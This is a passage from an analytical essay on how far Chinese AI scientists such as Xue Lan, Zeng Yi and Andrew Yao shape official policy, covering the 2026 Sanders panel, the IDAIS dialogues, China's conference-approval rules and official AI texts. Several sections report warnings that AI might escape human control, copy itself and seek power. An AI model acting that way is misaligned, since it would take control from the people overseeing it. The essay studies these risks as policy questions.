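Officials also ask for research. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), has made recommendations on China's own rules and studied those of other countries. The industry ministry has its own research centres, including one in CnAISDA that provides the ministry with research and technical services. Officials who commission a study also choose its question, so a scholar who fears loss of control may spend most of a report on data protection because the ministry asked about it.

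Scholars and think tanks also send officials short confidential memoranda known as *neican* (内参, "internal reference"). A leader who likes one may write a comment on it, which can prompt a ministry to act. Chinese universities count these comments as academic achievements. Outsiders rarely see the memoranda, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence. For example, Yao may warn of extinction in public but write to officials about training more computer scientists, or he may be more alarming in private than in public.

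Personal contact also matters. Chinese academics frequently advise high-level Party leaders, according to Singer and colleagues. Such advice seldom leaves a public record, so a scientist's list of posts can understate their access. The list can also overstate it, since a committee may meet rarely or its ministry may lose influence to a rival. Several ministries and agencies have shaped China's AI rules, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning agency, and a scientist with a seat on a science ministry committee will not necessarily be heard by the others.

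### Lectures to the Politburo

Several times a year the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, holds a "collective study session". An outside expert usually lectures on a subject, the members discuss it, and the general secretary gives a speech. The official readout summarises the speech at length and normally mentions the lecturer in one sentence.

Two of these sessions have been about AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first, on 31 October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, whose research includes computer vision and self-driving vehicles, lectured at the second, on 25 April 2025. The Politburo did not choose Yao, Xue or Zhang Ya-Qin for either. With only two lectures in almost seven years, most eminent scientists could not have been chosen, but the choices do not support the idea that the leadership relies on these three above all others.

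An invitation to lecture is some evidence of a scientist's standing. The Party would not put someone it distrusted in front of its most senior members, and its staff normally review the text in advance. The session also shows that the leaders think the subject is important, but not that they have adopted the lecturer's opinions. The warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in the 2025 readout comes from Xi's remarks. Zheng may have urged him to say it, or Xi's staff may have settled the message before Zheng began to write.

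Gao's case also shows how hard it is to infer the leadership's views from its choice of lecturer. He lectured to the Politburo in 2018, co-wrote the 2021 paper predicting a catastrophic default outcome, and played down the idea that AGI was near in 2024. Someone who assumed he spoke for the leadership could cite the paper as evidence that it was frightened, or his 2024 remarks as evidence that it was relaxed.

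### What Xue and Zeng told Senator Sanders

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol about the danger that AI poses to human survival. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal joined him in person, while Xue and Zeng took part by video from China. The event lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* lets readers distinguish what Xue and Zeng said as individuals from what a Chinese diplomat could have said in their place.

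Much of what Xue said resembled China's official positions. He said China was trying to balance innovation and safety. Its 2023 rules on generative AI similarly give equal weight to development and security. He wanted the United States and China to help poorer countries build their own abilities and so close the "AI divide", which is another regular Chinese theme. He rejected the idea of a race between the two countries and said the real contest was a global one to develop the best model that was also safe and reliable. Zeng came closest to official policy when he said nobody should hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Xi had agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of those decisions.

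In other answers, Xue and Zeng described Chinese law. When Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue said that his own committee had written general principles. China then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and later issued temporary measures on generative AI. He added that companies had made voluntary safety commitments. He called this approach "agile", meaning that regulators act quickly, accept some gaps and fill them later. They also work with companies to identify risks, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. Zeng described new rules from ten ministries on AI companions, which limit how intimate these services may become with children.

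Xue was speaking as an advocate of the system, but he said that it still had "weaknesses and problems here and there" and that governance was always playing catch-up. He was blunter about international efforts, saying that the summits, the UN's scientific panel and its planned dialogue on AI were together fragmented and less effective than they should be. China normally prefers to deal with AI through the UN, so a Chinese diplomat would probably have been less critical of the UN's role.

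Zeng went well beyond anything in the official texts. He said that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed the statement on superintelligence, and described its message as "we should stop superintelligence". He said the world was not ready for such a system, and nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping it from causing a catastrophe. People could lose control, he said, by giving AI the power to decide or by failing to notice when they needed to step in. Fast systems made the second more likely because they might act before anyone had identified the risk.

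He also doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI system completely safe, and cited the work of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematical proof. This stretches the mathematics somewhat, because Turing showed that no single method can settle certain questions about every possible program, which does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Zeng had himself signed the Beijing statement, which accepted mathematical proof as evidence of safety.

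Much of the rest of what Zeng said was his own, and a ministry is unlikely to have drafted it. He called AI a mirror of humanity, because his institute had sorted the threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each. He disagreed with Krueger's gloomy view of superintelligence and imagined a "super altruistic" AI that might learn kindness from people who had learned to treat animals better. He also cited Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher, on the unity of knowledge and action.

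Xue did not say at the event whether warnings of extinction were exaggerated, the question that gave it its title. Sanders put that question to Tegmark, Zeng and Krueger, but asked Xue whether countries had come together effectively. Broadband Breakfast nevertheless reported that all four panellists thought the warnings were not overstated. Xue may well think so, since he has signed texts that mention extinction. His answers were more cautious than Zeng's, and he also holds more senior posts.

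### How Xue's institute reported the event

I-AIIG published two accounts of the panel, and both differ from the transcript. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a news report, attributes to all four experts the views that AI could plausibly become uncontrollable if nobody acts and that current assessments may understate the danger. So a state-linked institute was willing to associate its own dean with a warning about loss of control. But the report leaves out Zeng's remark about stopping superintelligence. It also attributes to Xue two proposals he did not mention at the panel, mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk.

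The other account, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), is labelled a transcript of Xue's exchange with Sanders, but it looks more like his prepared notes. It contains a question about the "elephant in the room" of geopolitical rivalry that Sanders did not ask in that form, and it lacks Xue's answer about children and social media. Where the two versions overlap, Xue sounded a little more worried in speech. He told Sanders that AI was a change people "must learn how to cope with", where the institute's text has "embrace". He also opened his account of Chinese policy by saying that China recognised the risks, a sentence missing from the institute's text. Either Xue expressed more concern when he spoke than in a text written beforehand, or somebody later made his words more cheerful. The differences are small, and Xue was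 speaking a foreign language early in the morning, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that the official-sounding parts of what he said were the parts he had prepared.

### The critics and the replies

Before the panel began, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but America set the global standard. In the same post, quoted in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, he compared the panel to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president.

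Others more specifically linked Xue and Zeng to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to President Trump, called them "two top Chinese AI officials" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussions about AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs the lobby group Build American AI, called the two scientists members of "CCP-controlled organizations".

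In an editorial headline, the *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In the passage that Pekingnology quotes, the paper correctly identified Xue and Zeng as "two Chinese academics", but wrongly said they had argued for the UN to create guardrails. Xue had listed the UN's efforts among those that weren't working well enough, and had proposed "safe zones" for cooperation between the United States and China. Bessent's complaint doesn't depend on their being officials either. He objected to foreigners shaping American rules, and that objection would apply equally to academics from any other country.

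Grogan and Leamer's argument depends on the scientists' links to the state, and they are partly right about those links. Tsinghua is a state university under Party leadership, the AI governance committee belongs to a ministry, and Zeng says he is involved in making policy. The two scientists would probably not have appeared beside an American senator if the authorities had objected. But a seat on an advisory committee is not a public office, so it is wrong to call them "officials". Leamer's "CCP-controlled" is closer to the truth but proves less than he thinks, because nearly every senior scientist in China works for an institution that the Party controls, whatever their views on AI.

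Zeng did not ask the United States to stop alone. A critic could still argue that Beijing might find him useful without agreeing with him, if Americans were the only ones to follow his advice. That is a reasonable worry about how Americans might respond, but it is not evidence that he was delivering a message for Beijing.

Sanders responded by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* questioned the critics' motives. Leamer's group is backed by a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who had also criticised the panel. In NonZero's view, calling supporters of regulation unpatriotic helps the industry by discouraging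 both rules at home and agreements abroad. That may explain why the accusation was so popular, but the accusers' financial interest doesn't make them wrong.

Sanders did not treat his guests as negotiators. Two weeks after the panel, he cited their warning in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* as a reason for governments to act. He asked Trump and Xi, who had the power to do so, to let scientists share technical information and develop red lines, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

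### Access without authority

The authorities do not seem to have held the panel against Xue. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile dated 16 July, still lists him as head of the expert committee, and HKU's *The Hong Kong Global AI Governance Conference 2026* still lists him as a counsellor of the State Council. University biographies are often out of date, but at the end of July the *People's Daily* published an interview with him about the risks of AI and China's part in governing it, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. The Party's own newspaper would hardly have published it if he were in disgrace.

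So his advisory roles are good evidence that he has access to officials and that they trust him politically, but much weaker evidence that the leadership shares his fears. The science ministry chose him to chair its committee in 2019, several years before he signed *Managing extreme AI risks*, when he was already one of China's best-known scholars of technology policy. Leaders who thought talk of extinction was absurd would have had almost as much reason to choose him as leaders who took it seriously.

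Xue also cannot commit the government to anything. In April, he proposed that the two countries work together on safety protocols, and the version of the proposal on his institute's website specifies protocols for emergencies. In September, Bessent, an American official, put a similar idea to Chinese government representatives in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents, and that the proposal left out export controls on chips. The day after Bessent made the proposal, Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

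## Whether hosting a dialogue means official approval

The second IDAIS meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that runs the dialogues, organised it with the Beijing Academy of AI. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), on the first day the scientists discussed safety research and possible forms of regulation, and agreed their statement on red lines. On the second day they presented it to "senior Chinese officials and CEOs" and discussed existential risks. According to the release, the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement".

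That remark and the Financial Times' reading of the officials' presence as tacit official endorsement are the main evidence that the Chinese government approved of the statement. The release names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but doesn't give the officials' names, ministries or ranks. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) doesn't mention the officials. It quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, on the "remarkable agreement" he found there, but he was describing the forum, not the government.

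*AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports 24 signatories to the red lines. The only senior Chinese official it names among them is Fu Ying, who had left her post as vice foreign minister more than ten years earlier. It also mentions British government officials among the signatories. If an official's presence amounted to endorsement, Britain would have endorsed the red lines more clearly than China did.

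The report of enthusiasm therefore depends on the organisers' account. They attended the meeting and probably described it honestly, but they also wanted it to look like a success, and officials tend to be polite to famous foreign guests. According to the release, the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation, which Chinese officials could welcome without accepting foreign audits of their regulations. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke on AI governance at another forum in Beijing. He said AI could threaten humanity's common interests, but Concordia AI found no new official position in the speech.

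Chinese officials are willing to appear by name at the Academy's other events. Li Meng, then a vice science minister, addressed its 2020 annual conference, which about 150,000 people watched online (Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government, *2020 BAAI Conference opens online*, 2020). Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening of the 2025 conference (Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government, 2025). The officials at the IDAIS session may have wanted to listen without being publicly associated with the red lines, or the organisers may have promised everyone confidentiality. Either way, nobody outside the room can check what the officials said or hold a ministry to it.

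### What kind of talks these were

Diplomats call talks between governments track 1, talks among private experts track 2, and talks that mix officials with private experts track 1.5. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) classifies IDAIS as track 2, which fits the first day in Beijing. The second day was closer to track 1.5, although the officials came to hear a finished text and there is no sign that they helped write it. The paper also classifies Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversation with Xi as track 2, so a dialogue with that label may still have included government officials.

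The tracks differ in who can make commitments and who publishes the record. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry co-chaired the first talks on AI between the Chinese and American governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, and his department published a readout. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found very limited consensus in the readout and no agreement. The two governments began another dialogue in September 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

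The China Development Forum, where Wu gave his speech, is an example of track 1.5. A research centre under the State Council runs it at the state guesthouse in Beijing. In March 2024 the centre's deputy director, Zhang Shunxi, chaired a panel on AI at which Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke alongside foreign executives, according to a summary published by the China Development Research Foundation. Xue told the panel that companies did not know what the government cared about most, that the government was unclear about the technology's possible risks, and that the two sometimes shared a "common ignorance". He was able to criticise the government's understanding of AI at an official event, in front of an official, so as an adviser he had more freedom than a spokesman.

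Tsinghua's security studies centre (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have run a more typical track 2 dialogue. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) counts nine rounds between October 2019 and February 2024 and attributes the conclusions to experts from the two sides.

The IDAIS statements did not need any government's consent, so they are far more specific than anything that came out of Geneva, but they also bind nobody. Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI pointed out that neither company had committed to any concrete safety measures as a result.

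### The Beijing Academy of AI

The Academy opened in November 2018. Accounts of who founded it differ slightly. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) credits the science ministry and the Beijing city government. The Beijing Municipal Government credits the city's science and technology commission and Haidian District. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) says the ministry and the city both guided the plan behind it. Most likely, the ministry approved the project and the city and district carried it out. The science minister and the mayor both attended the launch, and Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* (2018) places the Academy under the "direction and support" of the city and district governments.

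The Academy depends on the state for most of what it needs to survive. The government gives it money and data, and its other backers include Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. But the city set it up to work differently from a government department, as one of Beijing's ten "new-type" research institutions. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), these institutions give researchers more say over their research directions and spending, and assess them against long-term milestones.

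According to DigiChina, Huang Tiejun said when he was the Academy's dean that the scholars it funded could pursue any AI project they liked, except those on a "negative list" that the Academy did not publish. The state pays and sets the outer limits, and the experts choose within them. Under such an arrangement, the Academy's leaders could easily have decided on their own to host foreign scientists.

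Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, the Academy's founding chairman, had their own reasons to want the meeting. Huang had signed the pause letter a year earlier. Zhang had signed the Oxford statement, and in the same month as the Beijing meeting he told a Chinese round table that AI might lead to human extinction. According to Concordia AI, he suggested spending at least 10 or 15% of AI research budgets on safety, less than half the share called for in the statements he had signed. The Academy may still have received an instruction from above, but its participation can be explained without one.

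The Academy's earlier work is another reason not to treat its output as government policy. In 2019 its ethics centre, under Zeng Yi, published the Beijing AI Principles. DigiChina thought the principles might guide future regulation, so even a sympathetic observer saw them as a possible source of policy and not yet as policy.

### The hosts in Shanghai

The Safe AI Forum had two Chinese partners for the meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The city government supports both. Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, which carries his given name, Qizhi. He had helped to start the dialogues two years earlier, so his institute's role as host is good evidence of his commitment but little evidence of the city government's view.

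The Shanghai AI Laboratory's participation is more informative. The lab is one of China's best-known state-backed AI laboratories, and its director, Zhou Bowen, would have had a great deal to lose by hosting an event that the authorities disliked. But Zhou had been calling for more work on safety since his first public appearance as director, so he also had a personal reason to agree.

The organisers again reported that the scientists met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, and again did not name the officials. This time they did not describe how the officials reacted. The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the meeting ended, which must have made it easier to find officials who were available.

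### Who has to give permission

A Chinese institution needs permission to hold an international conference. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the underlying regulation, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' rules on conference spending. Ministries, provinces and universities have added their own procedures.

| Permission | Who decides | What they check |
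|---|---|---|
| Internal clearance | The host's leaders and its international office; in some places also the Party propaganda department | Subject, speakers, guests, political risk |
| Ordinary international conference | A ministry or a provincial-level government | Need for the meeting, size, sensitive subjects or guests |
| Major international conference | The State Council | Meetings that are very large, touch on core national interests or involve very senior guests |
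| Temporary activity by a foreign nonprofit | The Chinese partner files with the police | Purpose, funding, threats to national security |
| Staff travel and foreign visitors | The employer | Purpose, people and content |

Universities can't approve their own international conferences. Under implementing rules posted by the China University of Mining and Technology, the education ministry approves ordinary ones. A scientific conference goes to the State Council if it has at least 300 foreign guests or 800 participants in total. For the social sciences, the thresholds are 100 and 400. A conference of any size also goes to the State Council if its subject touches China's core interests, "major sensitive questions" or important international questions, or if it is a high-level conference that a serving foreign minister or a former head of state will attend. The education ministry must also ask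 the foreign ministry or another ministry for a written opinion on meetings that involve ideology, Taiwan, foreign journalists or members of Western parliaments.

The Beijing meeting had far too few participants to need State Council approval because of its size. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reports that Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, took part in the Venice meeting. Her participation would probably have made State Council approval necessary if a Chinese university had hosted it.

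The Beijing Academy is not a university, so it may have gotten approval for its meeting differently. The nearest comparison is probably Hangzhou Normal University, a locally run institution that sends its applications to the provincial government's foreign affairs office. Beijing has the rank of a province, so the city government, which supports the Academy, probably also approved the meeting. The Chinese Academy of Sciences can approve its own ordinary conferences, so if Zeng Yi's institute had been the host, his employer could have approved the meeting on its own.

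Which level of government gave permission depends on how officials classified the subject. "Important international questions" is a vague category, and a cautious official could easily have put a meeting about weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI into it. If so, the permission came from the State Council and is stronger evidence of official approval. The organisers' accounts don't mention any permit, so the level remains unknown.

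Several people look at an application before it leaves a university. At Tsinghua, it goes from the academic to the department's foreign affairs officer, then to the department head, who assesses the risks of some meetings, and then to the international office. The university forbids staff to promise outsiders a conference before the reply arrives. East China Normal University, in Shanghai, also asks its Party propaganda department to sign.

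Peking University's regulations, revised in 2022, require conferences to serve the country's fundamental interests and to increase China's academic influence and "discourse power", its ability to shape how others talk about a subject. Organisers must find out beforehand who is coming and what they will discuss. The China Association for Science and Technology, which oversees the country's learned societies, told them in 2022 to assess ideological and public-opinion risks and to vet the main speakers and their planned presentations. The same notice encouraged questioning and debate. Under these rules, officials check whether a meeting could embarrass China and whether China gains from it, but they are not required to decide whether the speakers are right.

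Under the 2017 law on foreign non-governmental organisations, a foreign group with no registered office in mainland China may carry out temporary activities there only with a Chinese partner, such as a public institution. The partner must obtain any approvals needed and file the plans with the police at least 15 days before the activity starts. Exchanges between scientific research organisations are covered by other regulations. The Safe AI Forum was then a project of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, so the Beijing meeting could have fallen under either the law or those regulations. Shanghai University cites the law in its 2022 rules on foreign visitors. Hosts there must submit the purpose, names and content of each visit in advance, and the university's international department must approve it.

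Chinese scientists also need clearance to attend meetings abroad. In August 2020 Peking University extended this requirement to online meetings with foreign hosts. According to Human Rights in China, an advocacy group that published the notice, staff and students had to apply at least 15 days ahead, as they would for a trip abroad, and the rules for official trips also required a report afterwards. The group argued that such rules deter people from taking part. Tsinghua is a state university under the same ministry and very probably has similar travel rules, so Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are unlikely to have gone to Oxford or Venice without permission.

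### Whether permission means agreement

The common claim that nothing of this kind happens in China without approval is largely true of conferences. Peking University lets scientific meetings with fewer than 30 foreign guests skip the annual planning round, but they still need approval. The few exceptions are technical. Jiangsu province, for example, does not apply its procedure for international conferences to meetings between people from only two countries, but IDAIS includes people from more than two.

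Whoever approved the Beijing meeting did not necessarily agree with the statement it produced, partly because they had to decide before the statement was issued. Peking University wants applications for an ordinary conference four months ahead. The Oxford meeting was on 31 October 2023 and the Beijing meeting began 131 days later, so under a similar deadline the Academy would have had to apply within about ten days of Oxford. The China Association for Science and Technology asks for only one month's notice for meetings it can approve itself. But even a month ahead, officials could review only the subject and the guest list, unless the organisers had already shown them a draft of the statement.

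Permission is also weak evidence of the leadership's views if officials would have given it anyway. Most conferences in China discuss subjects on which the leadership has no view. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials would clear a meeting on AI catastrophe 95% of the time if China's leaders shared the scientists' fear, and 85% of the time if the leaders merely tolerated it. Clearance would then be only about 1.1 times as likely if the leaders shared the fear, so someone who was 50% confident that they did should become 53% confident after learning that the meeting was cleared.

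Clearance does, however, at least show that the subject is acceptable. The rules require extra scrutiny of ideology, Taiwan and "sensitive" subjects, and a host who proposed a meeting on Party control of the courts, for example, would not expect approval. On the same invented scale, if the authorities would clear a meeting on a subject they found offensive only 5% of the time, clearance is 17 times as likely under mere tolerance as under hostility. The Beijing meeting is therefore strong evidence that the Chinese authorities did not regard talk of human extinction by AI as subversive, though it is very weak evidence that they believed it.

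The true figures are hard to estimate, partly because hosts censor themselves. An institute that expects a refusal won't apply, so officials could approve nearly every application they receive and still strictly limit what scientists discuss.

The permission for the Shanghai meeting means somewhat more than the permission for the Beijing one. By July 2025, anyone reviewing the application could read three earlier IDAIS statements, including demands that would constrain China itself, and see that Western newspapers had reported the Beijing meeting as a sign of official endorsement. The leadership could easily have prevented another meeting in China if any of this had annoyed it. Officials evidently found the dialogues harmless or useful.

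### Five degrees of sanction

Official sanction, in the sense of permission or approval, comes in degrees that people often run together:

1. **Not forbidden.** Nobody in authority stops the event.
2. **Cleared.** Someone with the power to refuse gives permission.
3. **Attended by officials.** Serving officials come, whether or not they speak.
4. **Reported approvingly by the state.** A ministry or a Party newspaper praises the event or its conclusions in public.
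5. **Adopted as policy.** A body with the authority to do so puts the conclusions into an official text.

| Dialogue | Highest degree the evidence supports | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Cleared, probably | State universities normally approve their staff's trips |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Attended by officials | The organisers' account, without names |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Cleared, probably | Travel rules; one of Tsinghua's institutes publicised the trip |
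| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Attended by officials | The organisers' account, without names |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Cleared, probably | Travel rules; Tsinghua publicised the statement |
| Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue, 2019–2024 | Cleared, probably | Tsinghua publicised the results |
| China Development Forum panel, March 2024 | Attended by officials | A State Council research centre ran it and a named official chaired it |

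Tsinghua's publicity does not raise the Venice meeting to the fourth degree, because a university institute advertising its director's travels is not the state praising his conclusions. Zhang Ya-Qin directs the university's AI industry institute, which posted news of the meeting in English and Chinese. The Chinese post was blunter: the English introduction refers to "AI risks", while Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) describes catastrophic risks and warns that misuse or loss of control could be disastrous for all humanity. According to a note at the top, the institute copied the Chinese article from the Safe AI Forum's own social media account. Still, the post shows that the university saw no need to hide the conclusions from Chinese readers.

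Attendance by officials can also mislead when the event is large. The science ministry and the Shanghai government organise the World AI Conference, and Premier Li Qiang opened it in July 2024. The next day Concordia AI held a forum there on the safety of the most advanced AI, with Zhang Ya-Qin among the speakers. The organisers must have accepted the forum as part of the programme, but the premier was opening a whole conference, with hundreds of products on show, so his speech was not an endorsement of the forum.

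None of the five IDAIS meetings can be confidently placed above the third degree. Zhang Ya-Qin said that China was among the governments that had used the statements as a reference. This suggests that some officials read them carefully, but officials also read proposals they later reject. The Beijing meeting could have been placed at the fourth degree if a ministry readout had named the officials who met the scientists there and recorded what they said in favour of the red lines.

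## How official documents compare with the scientists' statements

No ministry is known to have endorsed an IDAIS statement, but the Party and the government publish their own documents on AI. The table gives the wording in each of the main documents that comes closest to a warning about loss of control.

| Text | Who issued it | Force | Closest wording | What the context points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
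| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi and the foreign ministry | None; principles for other countries | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Diplomacy; no danger specified |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Central Committee | Binds officials, but is not a law | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Public safety |
| Politburo readout, April 2025 | Politburo, summarising Xi | Guidance to officials | "safe, reliable and controllable" | Public safety and national security |
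| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Chinese government, at a conference in Shanghai | None | "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | Diplomacy and development |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, September 2025 and 2026 | Standards bodies under the internet regulator | Voluntary, but a benchmark for regulators | "preventing loss of control" | Technical failure, misuse and content control |
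| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress | Sets priorities for 2026–2030 | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" | Growth, jobs and public safety |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | The Party's leader | Guidance to officials | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Technical failure, perhaps; also diplomacy |

### Party and government texts, 2023 to 2025

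Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme, as the China Media Project notes. The AI initiative's phrase about human control closely follows the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. In the passages MIRI quotes, the foreign ministry's text also supports using AI to prevent AI risks and discussing a new institution at the United Nations. Xi's name gives the document a high rank, but it imposes no duty on any developer. The phrase also does not indicate how people might lose control, so a government could have written it out of worry about that risk or only to look responsible.

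The Third Plenum decision was written for Chinese officials, which makes its wording more informative. Sheehan says a more literal translation of its clause on AI would be "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The clause is in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers. Sheehan is confident that the clause is not about censorship, because the Central Committee dealt with AI-generated content briefly in a separate section. But the clause comes straight after a call for stronger cybersecurity, so the drafters may have had hacking in mind as much as AI escaping human control.

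Two later texts differ in the risks they address. The official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the dangers in the scientists' statements. The *People's Daily* commentary called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for large general-purpose models to be controllable. The explainer has more authority because it was published with the decision. The Central Committee had evidently put AI among large-scale threats to the public, but it had not said that AI itself might escape human control.

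In the April 2025 readout, Xi wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Leaders had used this phrase for years, and Sheehan thought they had mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. Xi also called, more concretely, for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That request is close to the plenum's language on biological dangers, which suggests the leadership was starting to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies.

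The Action Plan of July 2025 adds little. MIRI's memo, which collects promising official statements, cites only the plan's call for a safety framework, so the plan probably has no clause on loss of control. The plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by calling AI an "international public good". Tsinghua's headline about the Venice statement had used almost the same term for AI *safety*. The scientists wanted governments to share the means of preventing a disaster, whereas the government was offering to share the technology.

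### The regulator's frameworks

The most explicit official warnings come from below the top leadership. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its drafters could not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Replication and power-seeking had been two of the five red lines in the scientists' Beijing statement six months earlier.

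Version 2.0, published a year later, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its other additions. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. An appendix puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI and says people should keep "the final decision-making authority". The drafters suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for "extreme situations". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

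The framework's authority is limited. Two technical bodies under the regulator issued it: TC260, which writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. It covers nearly thirty risks, and would probably include loss of control whether or not the leaders feared it, because people who compile such lists try to leave nothing out. It also doesn't show which risks matter most. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank did rank them, and made loss of control of AGI a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

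The standards regulators adopt are a better indication of their priorities, and so far the scientists' worst fears have featured more in plans for standards than in finished ones. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft roadmap of the standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced models, in the standards plans of that period. But *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national standards on AI security to reach final form dealt with current harms. Later guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

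This may be changing. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the safety of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) reports that TC260's working group on AI security has also discussed two projects for mandatory standards.

### The documents of 2026

The Five-Year Plan far outranks the frameworks, since it shapes budgets and the incentives of officials across the country. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI and finds much more about safety than in the previous plan, which referred briefly to safety technology. The new plan calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, but the only concrete risks it names under this heading are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Concordia AI makes the fair point that a document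 that must last five years can sensibly concentrate on institutions and leave the risks open, but the drafters still chose familiar risks as their examples.

The plan also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can mean just a more general kind of AI, but this goal is still hard to reconcile with the statement Yao signed calling for a ban on superintelligence.

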